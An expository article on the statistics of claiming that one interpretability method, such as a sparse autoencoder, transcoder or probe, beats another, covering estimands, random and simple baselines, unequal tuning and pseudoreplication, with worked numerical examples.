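# Statistical standards for claiming that one interpretability method beats another

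## What is compared, and what "method A beats method B" asserts

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it concerns language models, which turn text into long lists of numbers and pass them through a stack of layers to predict the next word. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. They determine what the model does, but people can learn little from reading them directly, partly because a single unit, or neuron, tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers have therefore devised methods that translate activations into terms a person can understand.

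A paper that introduces a new interpretability method usually reports that it does better than an older one. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) makes this claim in its title. Such a claim rests on a difference between scores, which may come from the methods, the random seed or the choice of test. To judge the evidence, we first need to know what the scores measure and exactly what "A beats B" means.

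### The methods

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the basic form given by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, an encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x from h. Training minimises the squared error of that approximation plus a penalty on the entries of h that pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Each entry of h is called a latent. Ideally, a latent has one recognisable meaning. For example, it might be active on every word that begins with S and on no others.

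Most variants change how the SAE stays sparse. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of h and sets the rest to zero, and BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and keeps the latent off below it. Matryoshka SAEs instead learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, so that a broad concept such as "mammal" can keep its own latent next to a narrow one such as "pig". Any SAE can be described by its width, the number of latents in the dictionary, and its L0, the average number of latents active at once.

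A transcoder has the same sparse middle layer as an SAE, but it predicts a model component's output from that component's input. The component is usually an MLP, a block that processes the activation at each position in the text separately. Suppose an MLP responds to "Paris" by adding information about France. An SAE trained on the MLP's output could have a latent for "France", while a transcoder could have one that links "Paris" in the input to "France" in the output. Paulo and colleagues also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output.

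A probe is a simpler method. It is a classifier, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off, trained to predict one property from the activations. In one task collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model is given an athlete's name and the probe predicts whether the athlete plays basketball (Jimmy Butler, yes; Steve Balboni, no).

A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, one can average its activations over texts that mention the bridge, subtract the average over texts that do not, and add a multiple of the result while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering and concept detection, calls this method difference-in-means. Other methods also produce steering vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via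 Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes Activation Addition, which uses the difference in activations between one pair of contrasting prompts, from Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses many pairs.

Circuit discovery looks for a small set of components, and connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. The standard example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, keeps the candidate circuit intact and overwrites the rest of the model with the activations it would have had on an altered sentence. It then measures the model's preference for the right answer and rescales it to give a faithfulness score, where 0 is the preference with everything overwritten and 1 is the full model's preference. If the preference is 4 in the full model,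 0 with everything overwritten and 3 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.75.

### Scores in place of an answer key

Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so two SAEs can't be compared by counting how many of those features each has found. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason benchmarking SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning. Circuits have the same problem, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, reports that researchers have not agreed on how to judge an interpretation's completeness, its minimality or how far it generalises.

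One partial way round this is to test methods on a model whose true vectors are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. The vector that each neuron adds is then known and can be compared with the vectors a method finds. In one layer, a transcoder's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 means the same direction), against 0.465 for an SAE's. This is the most direct kind of evidence available, but the model was built to be sparse, and the ranking may not carry over to ordinary models.

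For ordinary models, researchers rely on proxy scores, which are measurable quantities they hope will track quality. The oldest proxy for SAEs is how well they reconstruct the activation at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing, since it would amount to a list of all inputs. SAEBench therefore adds scores that are closer to what users want, and six of them recur in later comparisons.

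Sparse probing tests whether a few latents carry a given concept. The evaluator picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a probe on those alone and reports its accuracy on new text. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as telling a person's profession from a biography. High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent predicts the concept well on its own. The sae-probes score applies the same idea to the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes each probe by cross-validation, which compares several settings on held-out parts of the training data.

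To compute the autointerpretability score, a language model judge reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. It then uses only that description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents.

RAVEL tests whether someone can edit one fact without changing related ones. For example, the evaluator transfers selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) and still gives French as the language spoken there (the isolation score). The overall disentanglement score averages the two. Chanin's measurements of one SAE fit this definition, with 0.676 for cause, 0.736 for isolation and 0.706 overall, although the paper's appendix describes isolation as the combined score.

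Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased classifier. It is trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The evaluator switches off the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how well the classifier now recognises professions in balanced data. SCR is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain available, which is the gap between the biased classifier's original accuracy and that of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and the classifier trained on profession reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.10 / 0.35, or about 0.29.

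Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as dentists, attorneys and architects. The evaluator switches off the latents most relevant to one class. TPP is the drop in that class's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes (the formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign). If the dentist probe's accuracy falls by 0.12 and the others fall by 0.02 on average, TPP is 0.10. SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the evaluator removes, so results have labels such as "SCR top-10".

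How well these scores track quality is itself disputed, and Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all.

### Four claims in the same words

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an estimand as the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly. An estimator approximates that quantity from data. The paper focuses on claims about single models. For example, a probe's accuracy shows that a concept is readable from the activations, but people cite it as if it showed that changing those activations would change the output. Comparisons between methods can lead to the same mistake, because "A beats B" can refer to at least four estimands.

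| Claim | What someone asserts | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact claim | This trained SAE scores higher than that one | Difference between the two finished artefacts' scores, averaged over evaluation seeds |
| Training claim | Recipe A produces better SAEs than recipe B in this configuration | Difference between the average scores of all the artefacts each recipe could produce, averaged over training seeds and evaluation seeds |
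| Generality claim | Recipe A is better across configurations | Average of the training difference over a stated population of models, layers, widths, sparsity levels and tasks |
| Usefulness claim | A helps more with a task | Difference in the task's outcome between a user who has A and one who has B, or only the existing tools |

An artefact claim is enough for someone choosing which of two public SAEs to download, but it is little help in deciding how to train the next one. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed this with text-labelling networks. They trained the same network many times, changing only the random numbers, then split the results into two groups and compared pairs across the groups. A standard significance test should have found a difference in at most 5% of pairs, but it found one in 11% to 34%,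 depending on the task. The two trained networks in each pair really did differ, but it would be a mistake to infer that their training methods differed, since those were identical.

The difficulty with a generality claim is specifying what the average runs over. Paulo and colleagues tabulate five combinations of base model, dictionary size and sparsity, and on one of their autointerpretability scores the skip transcoder leads the SAE in all five, by 4.1 to 15.1 percentage points. This evidence is consistent, but they trained plain transcoders only on the smallest of their four base models, so for the larger models the "transcoders" in the paper's title are skip transcoders. Five hand-picked combinations also do not define a population. The result can also depend on how the configurations are weighted. If A leads by 0.05 in one configuration and trails by 0.01 in four others, it wins on average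 but loses in most cases, so a paper has to state which of these it means by "better".

A usefulness claim is about the user's result rather than the method's own score. Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five ordinary probing methods. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and records its test AUC (the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). The estimand is the change in test AUC when probes built on SAE latents are added to the quiver. This is a fairer comparison than a head-to-head average, because a method that loses on most datasets could still improve the user's result by winning where the others fail. In ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose SAE probes on 14 of 113 datasets, and overall test AUC fell slightly.

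Wu and colleagues compared methods on steering, with a language model rating each output for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Prompting came first and finetuning second, while SAEs were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded that SAEs come close to LoRA, a parameter-efficient form of finetuning, on the same benchmark when their supervised procedure is used to select and label the latents. The two results are compatible because the performance of SAE steering depends on how the user finds the right latent. SAE steering with a different selection procedure is therefore a different method, with its own estimand.

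### Statistical terms on one pair of scores

Chanin scored two public SAEs with sae-probes at k = 5, five times each, using a new evaluation seed each time. Both come from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and were trained on activations from layer 12 of the two-billion-parameter model. The SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.806 and the one with 65,000 averaged 0.800, so the estimated difference is 0.006 in favour of the smaller SAE.

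The standard deviation describes how far single results typically lie from their average. It was 0.001 for the smaller SAE and 0.002 for the larger. The standard error describes how far an estimate, such as an average, would typically move if someone repeated the whole exercise. For an average of n independent results, it is the standard deviation divided by √n. For the difference between two averages, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is √(0.001²/5 + 0.002²/5) = 0.001. More re-scorings would shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

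A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. It extends from the estimate by a multiple of the standard error in each direction. The multiple would be 1.96 if the standard deviations were known exactly. With five results a side they are themselves rough estimates, and the multiple rises to about 2.5, so the interval runs from about 0.0035 to 0.0085. (The published standard deviations have a single significant digit, which makes all these figures approximate.)

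A t-test divides the difference by its standard error, which here gives 0.006 / 0.001 = 6. The p-value is the probability of getting a ratio at least that far from zero if the two true scores were equal, an assumption called the null hypothesis. Here it is about 0.001, which is not the probability that the two SAEs are equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. Declaring a difference where none exists is a type I error. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, found that two tests then in wide use produced this error far too often in certain situations.

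Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, and it depends on how much data one collects. If an evaluator scores each SAE only once, Chanin's formula requires a gap of about 3.9 standard deviations, which is 0.008 for this score. If the standard deviation is 0.002 for both SAEs, a true difference of 0.006 would produce a gap that large about one time in four. Scoring each SAE five times lowers the required gap to about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.003 (Chanin's text has 1.0, which does not follow from the formula), and the same true difference would then produce a large enough gap about 99 times in 100.

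Effect size is how large the difference is, regardless of how strong the evidence for it is. It can be reported in the units of the score, here 0.006, or divided by the typical standard deviation of the two groups, which gives 3.8. Standardised effect sizes above 0.8 are commonly called large, but that label is misleading here because the standard deviation reflects only the tiny noise from re-scoring one fixed SAE. A standardised effect size can be interpreted only if the reader knows the source of the variation it is divided by.

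Every re-scoring used the same two trained SAEs, so the interval applies only to the artefact claim. The training claim rests on one SAE of each width, with no estimate of how much another training seed would have changed the result. The 113 datasets also stayed the same, so the interval excludes variation from the choice of tasks. A small standard error doesn't protect against bias either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies a point from general statistics here, that an estimator can vary little and still miss its target on average. If sae-probes gives narrow dictionaries higher scores for reasons unrelated to quality, scoring them five hundred times will make the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

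### Detectable differences and differences that matter

The gap of 0.006 is detectable, but a p-value can't show whether it is large enough to matter. That depends on the purpose, so the people making the comparison have to decide. The gap amounts to six more correct classifications in a thousand, which someone choosing an SAE to study by hand would hardly notice. But Chanin argues that SAE architectures advance by stacking small improvements, and in that setting a reliable gain of 0.006 from each of ten changes would be worth having.

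A difference can also be large enough to matter without being statistically significant. On RAVEL's cause score, the larger of the same two SAEs does better this time, by 0.021, which is three and a half times the gap on sae-probes. But re-scoring is much noisier there, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.019, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.002 to 0.044. A reader told, accurately, that the two "did not differ significantly" would be wrong to conclude that they were equally good.

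The remedy is to state the smallest difference that matters and compare the whole interval with it. If that difference is 0.01 for both scores, the sae-probes interval of 0.0035 to 0.0085 lies entirely between zero and the threshold, so the smaller SAE is better on this score, but by too little to matter. The RAVEL interval contains zero, the threshold and values four times the threshold, so the five re-scorings don't show whether the SAEs differ by enough to matter on that score.

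## Choosing what to compare against

How much a reader can learn about A from the result "A beats B" depends on B. Interpretability papers use three kinds of comparator, and beating each kind supports a different conclusion.

A null comparator is a copy of the method or the model with the learning removed, usually by replacing trained weights with random numbers. Beating it shows that the score responds to something learned, which should be the minimum requirement. A simple method is easy to run and already available, such as reading the model's raw neurons or fitting a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the activations, converted to a probability). Beating it shows that the new method's added complexity improves the result. The strongest tuned rival is the best existing method for the same job, given the same information and tuning as the new one. Only a win over that rival supports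 a claim to have advanced the field.

A comparison against a strong competing method still needs a null baseline. Two SAE architectures may differ reliably by 0.01 on a score that a random dictionary would match, in which case the ranking is no evidence of which one recovers more of the model's features.

### Null comparators

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance test by chance.

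Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods produce the same kind of result. They gave BERT, a language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence, which indicate the sentiment.

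Their first remedy is to run the same method on the same architecture with random weights and use the result as the null hypothesis. For probing, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They still call this comparison "a very low bar". Incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, so an explanation that beats random weights may still be wrong. They want researchers to test explanations against plausible alternatives.

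*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this null to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar autointerpretability and reconstruction scores. The later conference version was retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which implies that the problem is with the metrics rather than the SAEs. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly reports, second-hand, that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the autointerpretability pipeline.

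Circuit discovery methods can also be compared against a random baseline, which shows whether a method's score is better than chance. Mueller and colleagues gave every connection in a model a random importance and built circuits from the highest-ranked ones. They scored each method by how far its circuits' faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama 3.1, random circuits scored 0.74, and a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients scored 0.00. Information flow routes, a published method that ranks connections by the similarity of vectors, scored 0.84. That is worse than random, although the method beat random circuits in most other combinations of model and task.

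### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and left the language model alone. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder gives each latent a direction in activation space. If the usual scores reflect what an SAE has learned, they should drop sharply when one of these parts stays random. The authors built three baselines:

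- **Frozen Decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder's vectors are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The directions start random and may move, but after each training step the program pulls back any whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8.

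Each baseline was trained on 500 million tokens, with the same data and settings as the full SAE. The figures below are for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for, and causal editing is the RAVEL disentanglement score.

| Variant | Explained variance | Sparse probing (k = 1) | Causal editing |
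|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline comes that close on both.

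The paper also tests the gaps for statistical significance, with three seeds for each method, two SAE architectures and three combinations of model and layer. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. On probing and editing together, it was significantly better in 39 of 48 comparisons with the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder, but in only 2 of 12 with the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

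The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also the least random of the three. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore raise a latent's cosine with a feature from 0.02 to about 0.6 without breaking the constraint. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents could reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and they conclude that this baseline can't align with real features. The calculation rules out an exact match but still allows a cosine of 0.6. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3, the scores fell only a little further, to 0.637 for probing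 and 0.681 for editing.

The Frozen Decoder has a different weakness as a null. Sparse probing and autointerpretability depend only on when latents are active, and this baseline's encoder, which controls that, is fully trained. For those two scores the Frozen Encoder is the closest to a null, and it does clearly worse than the trained SAE. It scores 0.638 on probing, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Only about 30% of its latents have an autointerpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averages 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88. So the near-equality reported in the abstract comes largely from baselines that had learned a good deal.

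### Are the SAEs at fault, or the metrics?

If a random baseline matched a trained SAE on every score, it would mean that either the SAE learned nothing useful or the scores can't detect what it learned. Telling these apart requires other evidence about the SAE, which Korznikov and colleagues provide with synthetic data.

In one experiment, each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Four SAE architectures were trained with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the approximate number active at once. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK found 99.9% of the features.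 When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well and still miss most of the features. It is weaker evidence about SAEs on real models, partly because the architectures differ so much. The paper dismisses TopK's success as an artefact of the simplified data, because partly frozen TopK SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones on real activations. But this argument relies on the same scores that the paper calls insufficient. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. At the same sparsity, its average best cosine similarity with the true features was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

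Separate evidence also casts doubt on the metrics. On layer 16 of Llama 3, one Frozen Decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, close to the trained SAE's 0.527. This is probably because an edit that changes nothing gets about 0 for cause and about 1 for isolation, which average to 0.5. The trained SAE was barely better than doing nothing on that layer, so the near-tie can't show whether its latents are real. A supervised method that edited facts successfully at the same layer would help by showing that a better score was possible.

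Chanin found that when the evaluator removes 500 latents, an SAE's SCR and TPP scores fall as it trains. These versions of the metrics therefore rank a barely trained SAE above the finished one.

Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matched latents in SAEs for image models to attributes that people had labelled, such as a striped belly on a bird, then changed one attribute in an image and checked whether the matched latents responded. Of the scores the paper evaluated, only its own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. It also subtracts the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same width, because a wider dictionary has more latents to choose from and will contain better matches by chance.

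*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics and biomedical vocabularies. Its control replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents (131,072), the same sparsity and the same extra weight on rare latents. The plan, fixed in advance, was to stop crediting the SAE's learned features if the random version came within noise of the SAE on at least 8 of 16 rows. The SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random dictionary did worse than the plain activations on every row. This null is stricter than the partly trained ones because nothing in the random encoder had been fitted to the model's activations.

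Near-equality on a score is therefore mainly evidence against the score. The claim that SAEs miss most features has to rest on the synthetic results, which vary by architecture. Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Korznikov and colleagues, but they have softened their own conclusion, and the evidence supports the softer wording. In the first version's abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they reported 9% recovery for SAEs in general and inferred that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. In the latest version, they limit the figure to three of four architectures and conclude that current metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

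### Simple methods

A method can beat a random baseline and still lose to a simpler method. Mueller and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are better than raw neurons for finding where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the country a city belongs to. They used the same supervised procedure to select latents and neurons, so only the type of unit differed. They then replaced the selected units' values with those from a run on another input and counted how often the output changed as it should if those units held the result.

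Public SAEs were available for 16 combinations of model and intermediate result. Averaged over layers, SAE latents scored lower than neurons in 14 of them, tied in one and led by one percentage point in the other. For the answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma 2, latents scored 76% and neurons 89%. Using only the best layer for each, latents led in 4 of the 16, which reduces the neurons' overall advantage but does not reverse it. Distributed alignment search, which uses labels to learn its own directions, generally did best.

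A dictionary that needs no training of its own can also be hard to beat. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) takes one directly from the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn a model's last activation into scores for the next word. In sparse probing on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, this dictionary reached 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. This suggests that much of an SAE's sparse probing accuracy can be achieved without training one, though the dictionary isn't a null baseline, because its weights come from a trained language model.

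Comparing against simple methods matters for qualitative findings too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an SAE latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including some that a well-known dataset had labelled grammatical. The SAE seemed to have exposed errors in the data, but they later found that ordinary logistic regression picked out such sentences too. Another latent appeared to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's but was mostly active on full stops, which led them to discover that the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in one. Logistic regression led to the same discovery. The grammar latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that a panel of three language models judged mislabelled.

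### Strong rivals and equal effort

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how the strength of the baseline can decide the result. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that probes on SAE latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. In the replication, SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, as the Anthropic researchers had, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6% across the 60 datasets they tested this way.

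The SAE probes could now use the whole text, while the baseline still used one token. To make the comparison fair, the Anthropic team had applied the same pooling to the baseline, taking the highest value of each raw dimension. But this pooling suited only the SAE probes. A raw dimension has no particular meaning, so its highest value is not very informative, and the pooled baseline performed poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. When they used validation data to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of each method, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

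Unequal tuning is a more common way to weaken a rival. Most methods have adjustable settings, such as a learning rate or a sparsity penalty, and authors usually try more settings for their own method. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score across sensible settings follows a normal distribution with mean 0.800 and standard deviation 0.010. The authors try 20 settings for their own method and two for the rival, and report the best score for each.

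The expected best of n independent scores is the mean plus eₙ standard deviations, where eₙ is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Settings tried (n) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eₙ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The authors' method is expected to reach 0.819 and the rival 0.806, a lead of 0.013 from tuning alone. Each of the 22 settings is equally likely to be the best, so the authors' method wins with probability 20/22, or 91%. Even if the rival were better by 0.010 at every setting, it would still be expected to lose by 0.003. If the settings really do differ in quality, rerunning each method's best setting with many seeds would make the lead more statistically significant without revealing the problem.

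The numbers in the table rise quickly at first and then slowly. Going from two settings to five adds 0.60 standard deviations, nearly as much as going from 20 to 100. Trying a modest number of settings for the rival method therefore removes most of the bias. If the authors had tried ten, their expected lead would have been 0.003.

Part of the lead may also come from noise in the scoring. If noise accounts for half the variance between settings, then on average half the lead disappears when the winning settings are scored on fresh data. The standard precaution is to choose settings on validation data and report the score on test data that wasn't used to choose them. This removes the part of the lead due to noise, but only equal tuning removes the part due to better settings.

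Studies in other parts of machine learning have shown that differences between methods can shrink when all of them are tuned well. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared several versions of the generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator, and found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined methods that train a network to place similar images close together. They found that most performed about the same with equal and careful tuning, although earlier papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods ten years older.

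Equal effort is harder to define than an equal number of settings. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for every probing method, but they narrowed down the SAEs by their average score on the test data, which favours the SAE probes. They also worked at the layer where the baselines did best, which favours the baselines. Mueller and colleagues state that they did not search settings exhaustively for any method, so some of their rankings could change with more tuning. The dispute over SAE steering was also about how much supervision went into choosing the latents. Researchers can at least report, for every method, how many settings they tried, over what ranges, with how much compute, and which data they used to choose the best one.

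## What counts as one independent observation

Counting the same evidence many times makes the standard error too small, so even a comparison against a strong, well-tuned rival can look more precise than it is. This mistake is easy to make with SAEs, because one training run produces thousands of latents to score, while each additional SAE needs another run.

### Experimental units and pseudoreplication

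For decades, biologists have studied the error of treating repeated measurements of one subject as independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes a drug trial on ten rats, five treated and five not, with each rat's coordination tested on three days. A t-test that treats all 30 measurements as independent has 28 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the variation), and a t-statistic of 2.1 then gives p = 0.045. But there are only ten rats, so the test should have 8 degrees of freedom, and the same t-statistic gives p = 0.069.

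The standard error can be wrong too, often by much more. Another of Lazic's examples has ten measurements on each of two rats from a population whose true average is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true average. Averaging within each rat first gives −46.3 to 119.4. That interval is too wide to be useful, but it correctly reflects how little one can learn about a population from two rats. Taking more measurements on the same two rats would narrow the first interval but barely change the second.

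The rat is the experimental unit here. Lazic defines an experimental unit as the smallest entity that an experimenter can randomly assign to a different treatment. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, used the term pseudoreplication for the error of testing for a treatment effect when nobody repeated the treatment on separate units or the repeats were not independent. He found it in 27% of 176 ecological experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, still found it in 46% of 200 animal studies, and only 22% had clearly counted their experimental units correctly.

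### Why 1,000 latents are not 1,000 replications

When a paper compares two recipes for training SAEs, the recipe is the treatment, and the researcher applies it to a whole SAE, so the experimental unit is the training run. The latents are what Lazic and colleagues call observational units, the things being measured, and measuring more of them does not increase the sample size.

Lazic and colleagues give three conditions for a genuine replicate, and latents from one SAE meet none of them. First, the experimenter must assign each unit to a treatment independently, but all the latents in an SAE get the same recipe together. Second, the experimenter must apply the treatment to each unit separately, but poor starting weights affect the whole dictionary. Third, the units must not influence each other, but latents are trained jointly to reconstruct the same activations, so what one latent represents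 affects what is left for the others. With one SAE per recipe, the effect of the recipe cannot be separated from the effect of the seed. Lazic and colleagues warn that no later statistical analysis can repair a wrong choice of replicate.

Separate training runs can also share too much to be fully independent. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs from different starting weights on the same stories in the same batches. Differences between those SAEs reflect the effect of the starting weights, so they can't be used to estimate how much the order of the data matters.

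Latents are nested in training runs, meaning each belongs to only one run. Latent 21 of one SAE has no special relation to latent 21 of another, and often has no close counterpart there. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched latents across image-model SAEs that differed only in their training seed. Li removed a latent's contribution from the image model's activations, did the same for its match, and compared the changes in the model's output. In three settings, the second change nearly reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of pairs. A new seed therefore produces a partly different set of latents, and sampling more latents from the old SAE can't show how the new ones would have scored.

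The experimental unit depends on the method. A steering method builds a new vector for each concept, so the concept can be the unit, with the prompts and generated texts nested in it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on how narrow training changes a language model's behaviour more widely, explicitly defines one unit as a prompt together with its paraphrases and every text the model generates from them. For one measurement, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold. But the paper also reuses one statistic at the row level, with 195 observations instead of 75.

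### The variance of a method's average

Suppose a researcher trains a recipe with S seeds and scores L latents from each SAE. The variance of the recipe's average score is

(seed variance) / S + (latent variance) / (S × L).

The seed variance measures how much the true averages of SAEs differ when only the training seed changes. The latent variance measures how much latents within one SAE differ from that SAE's average. L appears only in the latent variance term, so scoring more latents can't reduce the seed variance term.

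Suppose two recipes differ by 0.012 in average autointerpretability score, with three seeds per recipe and 1,000 latents per SAE. The standard deviation is 0.010 between seeds and 0.20 between latents. An analyst who treats all 3,000 latents per recipe as independent gets a standard error of 0.20/√3000 = 0.0037 for each average and √2 × 0.0037 = 0.0052 for the difference. The difference is then 0.012 / 0.0052 = 2.3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.02, so the analyst would report a significant improvement.

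The correct variance for each recipe is 0.010²/3 + 0.20²/3000 = 0.0000333 + 0.0000133 = 0.0000467. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.0000467) = 0.0097, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Three SAEs per recipe give only 4 degrees of freedom, so p is about 0.28 and the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.015 to 0.039.

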